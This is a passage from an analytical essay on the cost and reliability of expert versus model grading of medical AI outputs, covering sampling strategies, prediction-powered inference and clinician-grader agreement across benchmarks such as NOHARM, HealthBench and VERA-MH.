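This assumes that extra notes are free, which is nearly true for an AI scribe but not for cases that physicians have to write. *JHealthBench-L* planned 30 minutes to create each case and 15 for each reviewer. If creating a case costs $c$ times as much as one review, the best number of reviewers is about

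$$k = \sqrt{c \times \frac{1-r}{r}}$$

With $c = 2$ and $r = 0.43$, this is 1.6, and two reviewers (the number that *JHealthBench-L* used) do slightly better than one.

A hospital also finds more severe errors for the same money if only one reader checks each note. Suppose one doctor notices 80% of severe errors, and two doctors who read the same note notice 96% between them. If there is one severe error in every 100 notes, a hospital that pays for 1,000 readings would find eight errors by having one doctor read each of 1,000 notes, but only about five by having two doctors read each of 500.

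Assigning several reviewers to each item makes more sense when each grade has to be right. In NOHARM, for example, the physicians' ratings determine the score of every model tested later, so a wrong rating causes repeated scoring errors.

### Double-rating a subset

With only one reader per note, nobody can tell how many errors that reader missed. A compromise is to have a second reviewer grade some of the notes. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), expert panels scored 300 case diagnoses and a second human panel re-scored 30 cases. A sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate of agreement. If two reviewers agree on 24 of 30 yes-or-no grades, their true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 63% to 91%.

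The second reviewer's results can also be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose both read the same notes, each finds ten severe errors, and five are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so presumably finds about half of all errors. The total is then about 20, and since the two found 15, they missed about five. This estimate is probably too low, because subtle errors are hard for everyone to find.

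Some types of error need a second reviewer more than others. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), pairs of clinicians judged whether errors planted in medical answers could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They agreed 84% of the time on nine types of error but only 36% of the time on the rest, which is less than the roughly 55% expected from random answers in the same proportions. A second reviewer adds little on the nine types. On the others, two reviewers will usually disagree, so the money might be better spent on clearer instructions or a third reviewer.

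### Sending only some notes to senior experts

Senior experts cost more, so many reviews save them for disputes. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two experts agreed on 326 of 500 questions about cancer patients' records, and both declined to answer another 29. That apparently left 145 questions (29%) for an adjudicator, who settled 143 of them.

The senior expert never sees an error that both reviewers missed, but random audits can catch some of these errors. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, senior clinicians checked a random sample of about 20% of the cases that remained after an earlier screening.

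A model can also help select which notes the experts read. Asgari and colleagues suggest that models could screen notes while clinicians inspect a sample of the results. Suppose a model flags 300 of 3,000 notes as suspicious. Having two doctors read those costs £3,000, and having them read a random 200 of the other 2,700 costs £2,000. The total is £5,000, compared with £30,000 for reading every note, and if the model screens well, the doctors will find most of the severe errors.

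But suppose the 200 unflagged notes are all clean. By the $3/n$ rule, up to 1.5% of all unflagged notes, or about 40, could still contain a severe error. Screening therefore makes it cheaper to find errors to fix, but not much cheaper to show that few remain.

### Reading the riskiest parts

Another way to save is to read only part of each note. About half of the major hallucinations in the CREOLA notes seem to have been in the plan, so a doctor who read only the plans would find many of them quickly. That doctor would miss most of the major omissions, though, because only 10% of them concerned the explanation and plan.

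Bologna and colleagues graded a random selection of sentences. Ratings from three sentences per answer correlated strongly (above 0.8) with ratings from six, at about half the cost. Grading three works well for an average score, but if one of the six sentences tells a patient on a blood thinner to take ibuprofen, a random three will miss it half the time.

Grading whole answers costs about the same as grading three sentences, but it can distort the results. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when reviewers graded them whole and 0.99 when they graded sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that reviewers marked the physicians down for being brief. Reviewers also agreed more about correctness when they graded by sentence, but much less about relevance. They agreed poorly under both methods on whether an answer communicated the risks, the question that comes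 closest to measuring dangerous omissions.

Reviewers can also read more notes from high-risk patients, as long as they correct for this afterwards. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 notes concern patients on blood thinners, and doctors read 500 of those and 500 of the rest (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Notes | Notes read | Major errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
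| On blood thinners | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 500 | 2 | 36 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 | 76 |

The estimated rate is 76 in 10,000, or 0.76%. Dividing 22 by 1,000 would give 2.2%, which is too high by a factor of nearly three. The corrected estimate is quite fragile, though. Each error found in the low-risk group represents 18 notes, so one more such error would raise the estimated total from 76 to 94.

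Researchers can correct for uneven sampling only if they know how likely each item was to be chosen. For *MamaReason* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 35 cases, only five of which the model had handled robustly. Such a selection is good for studying how a model fails, but the results describe only those 35 cases.

### Combining many model grades with a few expert ones

The model grader that Croxford and colleagues tested took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents per summary, so grading 10,000 summaries would cost about $500. Model graders make mistakes, but a method called prediction-powered inference uses a small number of expert grades to correct for them. The estimate is

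$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j - f(X_j)\bigr)$$

Here $f(X)$ is the model's grade for a note, $Y$ is the expert's grade, $N$ is the number of notes the model graded, and $n$ is the much smaller number that an expert also graded. The first sum is the model's average grade, and the second is its average error.

Suppose a model flags a major error in 5% of 10,000 notes. Doctors grade a random 500 of them and find major errors in 35, while the model flagged 30. The model missed 15 of the 35 and wrongly flagged 10 others. The correction is (35 − 30)/500, or one percentage point, which raises the estimate from 5% to 6%.

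The doctors' grades alone would have given 7%, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 2.0 points, as if the doctors had graded 620 notes instead of 500. That is a modest gain from 10,000 model grades. If the model and the doctors had disagreed on only 10 notes instead of 25, the margin would have been 1.3 points, equivalent to about 1,460 expert grades. If they had disagreed on more than about 31, the doctors would have done better to ignore the model. (A refined version of the method gives an unreliable model less weight.)

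Using several models as graders doesn't remove the need for expert grades, because averaging can't correct an error that every model makes in the same direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model graders with two clinicians, and all four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Pooling the models' verdicts improved little, if at all, on the best single model.

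The method also needs doctors who grade independently. In *MamaReason*, the clinicians could see the automatic verdict while they worked. A reviewer in a hurry might accept it, which would make the correction too small.

Rare errors are a problem here too. If one note in 1,000 contains a severe error, a random sample of 500 notes will contain none about 61% of the time. The doctors would then learn nothing about how many severe errors the model misses.

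### Paying once and using the grades again

Norman and colleagues argue that expert knowledge is cheap in the long run, because researchers can share it and reuse it with each new generation of models until the science or the law changes. Shah and colleagues' work shows how reuse can lower costs. At $100 an hour, their clinicians' 919 hours cost $91,900. A model then used the rubrics to score 57,610 notes from seven versions of the scribe, so the clinicians' time cost about $1.60 per note. Running the experiments cost about $3,600 per version, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026).

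The $29.50 per rubric is somewhat low because it spreads the cost over every rubric that passed a quality check. The study used only 1,646 of them, which brings the cost to about $56 per rubric used. The scribe's vendor paid for the work.

More importantly, a rubric can only cover what its author thought of. The clinicians wrote theirs after seeing three to five notes per case, and each criterion rewards something a good note should contain. If a later version of the scribe invents an allergy, the rubric may have no criterion that would lower the note's score, so someone still has to read some of the new notes.

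### Low pay, tiredness and doubtful credentials

A fixed fee per note rewards doctors who read quickly. At £5 per note, a doctor who spends five minutes on each earns £60 an hour, while one who spends 20 minutes checking every dose earns £15. None of these studies paid reviewers different amounts to see whether the grades changed, so the effect of low pay is unknown. Some doctors may do careful work for little money because they care about the result.

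There is also little evidence on fatigue. The study by Bologna and colleagues had only six physicians, who rated sentence-by-sentence grading as slightly more mentally demanding than grading whole answers (4.5 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale) but less frustrating. They regraded six answers at the end, too few to show whether they had become less consistent. Half of the clinicians who wrote rubrics for Shah and colleagues said they got faster over time, which could mean they became more skilled or less careful.

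Cheap reviewers may also be less qualified than they appear. Bologna and colleagues checked their physicians' credentials as well as they could, but warn that some might be outdated, overstated or false. The group also included radiologists and pathologists, who were grading answers to primary care questions. In the emergency department study described earlier, the least experienced physician was the only one who failed to remove an invented splint, though a single case is weak evidence.

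People running a review can test the doctors who read the notes by planting known errors in some of them. If a doctor catches only 60% of the planted severe errors, finding no other severe errors in 3,000 notes is no longer enough to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. With one such doctor reading each note, it would take 5,000 notes with none found.

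## What model graders can take over and what still needs an expert

Model graders cost a few cents per item, so using them for expert review could save money, but they do some parts of the review better than others. They can check an output against an expert's list about as well as physicians can. They are less reliable at judging how much harm an error could do, and there is little evidence on whether they would detect a danger that nobody had listed.

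### Matching an output to an expert's list

In NOHARM, physicians had already rated every listed action for each case. The grader classifies each action as fully addressed, partially addressed or not addressed in the tested model's free-text advice. One grading model extracts the recommendations and matches them to the list, and a second corrects the matches.

Wu and colleagues compared the grader's labels with 1,410 labels from three physicians. The grader's average weighted kappa with the physicians was 0.804, and the physicians' average with one another was 0.784. Using other models for the correction step gave 0.801 and 0.816, so the level of agreement doesn't depend on one product.

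None of this shows that a model can judge severity, because the severity ratings come from experts. Suppose the advice for a patient on a blood thinner never mentions ibuprofen. The grader marks "warn against ibuprofen" as missing, and the software looks up the experts' rating of 9 and records a severe error. If the experts had wrongly rated the warning 5, the software would record no error, and the grader's kappa would be the same.

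Wu and colleagues also describe the grader as very strict, because it often scores an action as omitted when the advice implies it without stating it. The physicians who labelled the same advice were presumably about as strict, or kappa would be lower. Some of the omissions that make up most of NOHARM's severe errors may therefore be actions a doctor would have taken anyway.

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets a physician-written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas give its macro F1 as 0.709. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", so a grader can't do well by always answering "met". If the grader and the physicians say "met" equally often, then

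$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{1+\kappa}{2}$$

and 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. The physicians' kappa with one another was roughly 0.37, so the grader matches them about as well as they match each other, which isn't very well. The task is harder than NOHARM's. Whether the advice includes a urine test is close to a plain fact, but whether an answer handled an emergency referral properly takes some judgement.

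Model graders do best on the narrowest tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses and next steps from other models' answers and checked whether those models had repeated a clinician's suggestion. Its precision was at least 0.95 and its recall at least 0.96, though only one clinician checked its output.

### A good grader on one task can be a bad one on the next

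*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,217 physician scores from seven studies, mostly for the quality of clinical reasoning, and gave eight models the rubrics the physicians had used. On a demanding 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' score 68% of the time, about as often as physicians matched each other (67%). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 matched it only 28% to 30% of the time.

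No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. Claude's average score was lower than the physicians' on one set of cases (71% against 88%) but higher on another (82% against 78%). A hospital that finds its grader scores discharge summaries slightly too low can't assume that it will also score medication advice too low.

Buckley and colleagues got better results by training a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. On three of the five tasks, its agreement with physicians matched or exceeded their agreement with each other. A much simpler method, putting scored examples in the untrained model's prompt, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

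When Buckley and colleagues left out a training step that balanced rare and common scores, weighted kappa on one task fell from 0.72 to 0.51, while raw agreement barely changed. The model had drifted towards giving everything the most common scores. Severe errors are rare, so a severity grader trained without this step could learn to call nearly everything harmless and still look accurate.

Accurate matching can't make up for a poor rubric either. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens of some cases, or about 40 words. It still earned at least 80% of the available points on four of five questions about managing a patient. They suspect that the rubrics give points for good guesses. A model grader or physician who follows such a rubric will give points for those guesses too.

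### Spotting an unsupported claim

Checking a claim against a source suits a model, but how well the model does depends on the kind of error. In the legal test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 did much better on invented cases than on wrong page references, and most of its warnings were false alarms.

A model can list possible errors with little effort, but its verdicts can change enormously with its instructions, as they did in *One note in three*, so an expert still has to set the threshold for what is worth correcting.

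### Grading the danger in conversations about suicide

The most thorough test of a model grading potential harm concerns chatbots' replies to people who may be suicidal. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) validated the VERA-MH benchmark. Language models played users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Clinicians wrote the ten user profiles, which ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk.

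Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part. They judged whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them directly, guided the user to human help, stayed supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do. They rated each point as "best practice" or "high potential for harm", or gave it a middle rating if the reply fell short but was unlikely to hurt anyone. They could also mark a point as irrelevant to the conversation. A 30-item form set out the criteria. For example, failing to offer a crisis line when the user needs one is enough for a "high potential for harm" rating.

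Using the same form as the clinicians, GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians about as often as they disagreed with one another, in 232 of 1,350 pairs of ratings compared with 229 of 1,350. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' majority rating. The higher alpha doesn't make GPT-4o better than a clinician, because the majority rating of three clinicians is more stable than one clinician's rating.

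In 61 of its 1,350 pairs (4.5%), GPT-4o chose one of the two safer ratings where a clinician saw high potential for harm. It made the opposite mistake in 53 pairs. The clinicians gave only about 323 high-harm ratings in total, so GPT-4o missed roughly 19% of them. The published counts imply that a second clinician would have missed between 10% and 18%, so GPT-4o was at best about as good as a second clinician at catching them.

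Bentley and colleagues also tried three other graders. The four graders caught between 77.4% and 84.9% of the high-harm ratings given by the clinicians' majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the fewest, although it had the highest overall agreement (alpha 0.82). GPT-5.2 caught the most, with an alpha of 0.78. These alphas are too close to rank the graders with confidence, but choosing by overall agreement would have meant using the grader that missed the most high-harm ratings.

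Each model also gave nearly the same ratings when it graded the conversations five times (alpha 0.92 to 0.98), so repeating the grading won't catch many of its mistakes. GPT-4o agreed most with the clinicians when users were at imminent risk and spoke openly about it, which is when the danger is easiest to see. Its alpha with the clinicians in these cases was 0.92 for GPT-4o's conversations and 0.71 for Gemini's, though each figure comes from only 30 conversations.

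All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark. They trained together and received feedback during the study, so outside clinicians would probably agree less with each other and with the model. The simulated users were also a weak point, because the clinicians' ratings of how openly a user spoke matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. Bentley and colleagues say that VERA-MH should not replace human oversight.

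### Severity with less guidance

The grader probably did this well largely because of the 30-item form. Experts had already decided that a missing crisis line is dangerous, so the grader mostly had to detect the omission. This is closer to NOHARM's matching task than to judging severity from scratch.

In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) gave their grader a looser task. They tested chatbots acting as counsellors, using simulated clients designed to draw out harmful replies, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the harm from 1 to 5. Two experts then gave yes-or-no verdicts on 100 dialogues. The grader's agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.33 with one expert and 0.39 with the other.

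Lee and colleagues nonetheless describe the alignment as strong, since the grader flagged over 90% of the dialogues that each expert considered harmful. But most of the dialogues were harmful, and the grader did badly on the rest. The published percentages imply that the first expert judged nine dialogues harmless, and that the grader labeled five of those harmful. For the second expert, the grader labeled 14 of the 23 harmless dialogues harmful. The check also counted every grade of 2 or above as harmful, including "minimal concern", so it can't show whether the grader distinguishes mild harm from severe.

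False alarms matter a lot in this benchmark because it revises the client's messages up to five times, stopping early if the grader flags harm. If the grader wrongly flags a harmless dialogue 20% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in six independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. The reported failure rates of 91% to almost 100% are therefore probably too high. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, regraded the replies and agreed with the first grader on only 41% to 62% of them, depending on the chatbot.

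Hospital decisions show a similar weakness. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 cases and had AI systems decide what to do at each step, using the information available at that point. A model grader and clinicians then rated each decision's potential harm from 0 to 3. Both had the patient's final diagnosis, and the grader also had a physician-written guide to the dangers of each disease.

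The grader called 50.0% of the decisions potentially unsafe, while the clinicians called 23.5% unsafe, with a kappa of 0.21. If all three figures describe the same decisions, the grader flagged about 72% of those the clinicians considered unsafe, but the clinicians agreed with only about a third of its warnings. The clinicians also agreed with one another less about harm than about anything else they rated, so part of the gap comes from the difficulty of judging harm.

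| Question for the grader | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Did the advice include this action? (NOHARM) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| How harmful was the reply, on a 30-item form? (VERA-MH) | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Was the final diagnosis acceptable? (Chen and colleagues) | 0.54 | |
| Did the answer meet this criterion? (HealthBench, converted) | About 0.42 | About 0.37 |
| Was the counsellor's reply harmful? (MHSafeEval) | 0.33 to 0.39 | |
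| Was the decision clinically unacceptable? (Chen and colleagues) | 0.28 | |
| Was the decision potentially unsafe? (Chen and colleagues) | 0.21 | |

The figures are kappas, except for VERA-MH's alphas, and they come from different material, so small differences between them aren't meaningful. The large differences suggest that agreement depends on how much of the judgement experts have already written down. Even the graders at the bottom of the table had a definition of each grade, and none of these studies tested a model without guidance.

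The table omits MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks, because it used a different statistic. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, its panel of model graders had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. The panel exceeded the agreement among clinicians only because that agreement was low.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests health assistants for patients. A panel of models came within one point of clinicians' ratings 93% of the time for conversational quality and 79% for clinical safety, the lowest of six dimensions. Being within one point is a lenient test. If the scale has five points, ratings picked at random would pass 52% of the time.

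Model graders can be harsher or more lenient than clinicians. Those in *PatientAgentBench* and Chen's study tended to be harsher, those in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* tended to be more lenient, and GPT-4o's errors on VERA-MH went both ways. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion. It cites a comparison of five graders in which the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

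### Two substitutes that no clinician has checked

Some researchers have tried to measure harm without expert grades. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, counts risky phrases in an answer. The score for an answer $x$ is

$$\frac{\sum_p w_p\, n_p(x)}{1+\log(1+|x|)}$$

where $n_p(x)$ is 1 if phrase $p$ appears in the answer and 0 if it doesn't, $w_p$ is a weight that Doshi set by hand, and $|x|$ is the answer's length. The phrases include instructions to start or stop a drug, prohibitions, doses, calls to seek urgent care, and names of high-risk medicines.

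The score does not measure whether the advice is correct. "Do not take ibuprofen with your blood thinner" scores as risky because it contains a prohibition and a high-risk medicine. An answer that omits the warning and recommends gentle stretching could score zero and so be rated safer, even though the omission might put the patient in hospital.

In Doshi's results, the smallest of three related models used urgent language in 0.5% of its answers and the largest in 33.5%. But urgent language is sometimes appropriate. One question came from someone who had had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours, and telling that person to get help quickly is good advice. Doshi says the score doesn't assess correctness and is meant only for comparing models. No clinician checked the scores, and the models were small and old. A hospital might still use such a score to decide which answers a doctor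 should read first, as long as it had another way to find omissions.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) uses models to grade harm in medical answers. Ministral-14B answered 3,000 medical questions, and five models, including Ministral itself, scored the 2,849 usable answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as wrong information, psychological harm and cost. An answer counted as "critical" if its median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4. By that measure, 13.4% of answers to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam were critical, as were 2.9% of answers about research abstracts.

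No physician graded any of these answers, so nobody knows how many of the critical ones were dangerous. One reason to doubt the label is that the instructions told the five models that scores from 0.2 to 0.5 meant "acceptable (minor concerns)", so an answer could be labelled critical even though three models had each rated it acceptable. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge this mismatch and say one of their two worked examples, flagged mainly for not listing alternative diagnoses, may be a false alarm.

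The five models also scored harm quite differently. One model's scores for wrong information averaged 0.40 times the panel's mean, and another's scores for social harm averaged 2.08 times the mean. Taking the median limits the influence of any one model, but it can't show that the middle score is right. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa didn't measure whether the answers were correct, although exam questions have answer keys and this would have been an easy first check. If critical answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others, the "critical" label would be hard to defend.

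### Noticing what nobody listed

NOHARM calculates precision from the recommendations that match a listed action, so an unlisted dangerous recommendation would apparently not lower the model's score. The same goes for a harmful reply that none of VERA-MH's 30 items covers.

Models can notice some gaps without a list, though. Wu and colleagues had models review and revise other models' advice, which improved the weighted scores when a strong model did the final review. Teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing work from their own company. The reviewing model must have added necessary actions, removed harmful ones, or both.

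In the same study, physicians and GPT-5.4 each suggested appropriate actions that the other had left out. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than both their actual answers and GPT-5.4's advice alone. A physician and a model together are therefore probably better at finding unlisted hazards than either alone.

There is little evidence on how well models can directly judge whether content is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which a model and human annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether medical answers had missing content. This figure is raw agreement, uncorrected for chance, so it may be misleadingly high. According to the paper, it is an open question whether a model can match skilled clinicians at judging completeness. A direct test would be to plant unusual hazards in notes, give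 models and clinicians no list of what to look for, and count how many hazards each group reports.

### Is human review irreplaceable?

The best case for human review is in setting the severity scale. Someone has to decide whether three weeks of needless dread counts as harm, and how many mild errors are as bad as one severe one. These decisions are about what matters to patients, and medical knowledge doesn't give a model, or necessarily a doctor, the right to make them. Patients might weigh dread quite differently from doctors. PrecepTron shows that a model can learn to imitate a panel's scoring from a handful of cases, but someone still has to choose the panel.

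Local knowledge is another reason to use an expert. A reviewer who works at a clinic might know, for example, that its software shows only the first two lines of the plan, so staff wouldn't see a warning on the third. This advantage is narrow, because a physician hired in another city wouldn't know this either, and someone could tell the model.

A model also can't be held accountable for harm to a patient, because it can't be struck off or sued. A person or an organisation has to answer for that harm. But people who are accountable for errors can still miss them. Lawyers have signed briefs without noticing that they were full of invented cases, and Chen and colleagues cite a hospital deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical documentation.

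The main argument for using model graders is that human reviewers are also unreliable. Clinicians checking the same summaries often disagree about what is an error, and people who read note after note will miss things. A model grader that catches 80% of high-harm replies may be an improvement on a single hurried doctor. It can also read every conversation instead of the sample a doctor would read.

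The claim that experts are irreplaceable is too strong for the routine part of the work. Once experts have written a detailed list and checked the model grader on a sample, there is little reason to pay physicians to tick off the items. The claim is much better supported for writing the list, setting the grades and checking for what the list leaves out.

A good reviewer explains what is wrong as well as giving a grade. Chen and colleagues gave AI systems feedback after their first error. The systems resolved 24.8% of the errors when told only to reconsider, and 73.6% when told the problem, the right action and the reason. However, new potentially unsafe elements appeared after 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the instructions only to reconsider, so a person or a model has to grade the corrected version too.

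### When the model knows more than the reviewer

All the agreement figures in this section treat the expert as the standard, which makes less sense as models overtake experts. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that Microsoft AI's system got 83% of very hard diagnostic cases right, while generalist physicians with reference materials got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

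Suppose one of these physicians grades the system's answers to the hard cases by diagnosing each case alone and rejecting any answer that differs. If the physician's chance of being right doesn't depend on whether the system is right, and they never give the same wrong answer, the physician would reject about 70 of every 100 answers, 53 of which would be correct. A model grader trained on these grades would learn to reject correct answers too.

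Real reviewers don't have to work this way. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, particularly if the answer includes a test that would confirm it. Reviewers can also have information that the model lacked. Chen's clinicians knew each patient's documented final diagnosis, so they didn't have to be better diagnosticians than the system, although knowing the diagnosis exposed them to hindsight bias. Several specialists with time to look things up, like those who rated NOHARM's actions, are also a better standard than one generalist working from memory.

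An expert's grade combines several judgments, and the model has more of an advantage on some than on others. For the ibuprofen error, the model may well estimate more accurately than the reviewer how often the two drugs cause a bleed. The reviewer may be better at judging whether this patient is likely to follow a written instruction that contradicts what the doctor said. The patient's view should count for more than either of theirs on how much risk of a bleed is worth accepting for relief from back pain.

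A disagreement between a model grader and an expert shouldn't automatically count as the model's mistake. In VERA-MH, the most common disagreement was that GPT-4o gave a rating of high potential for harm where a clinician gave a rating of best practice. Bentley and colleagues count these as overestimates of risk, which is reasonable when clinicians set the standard, but in some cases the clinician may have overlooked a danger.

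One way to find out would be to show a second expert both grades and the reasons for each, without saying which came from the model, and let that expert look up the evidence. If the second expert usually prefers the clinician's grades, they are still a good standard for testing the model. If the expert often prefers the model's grades, further training on the clinician's could make the model worse.
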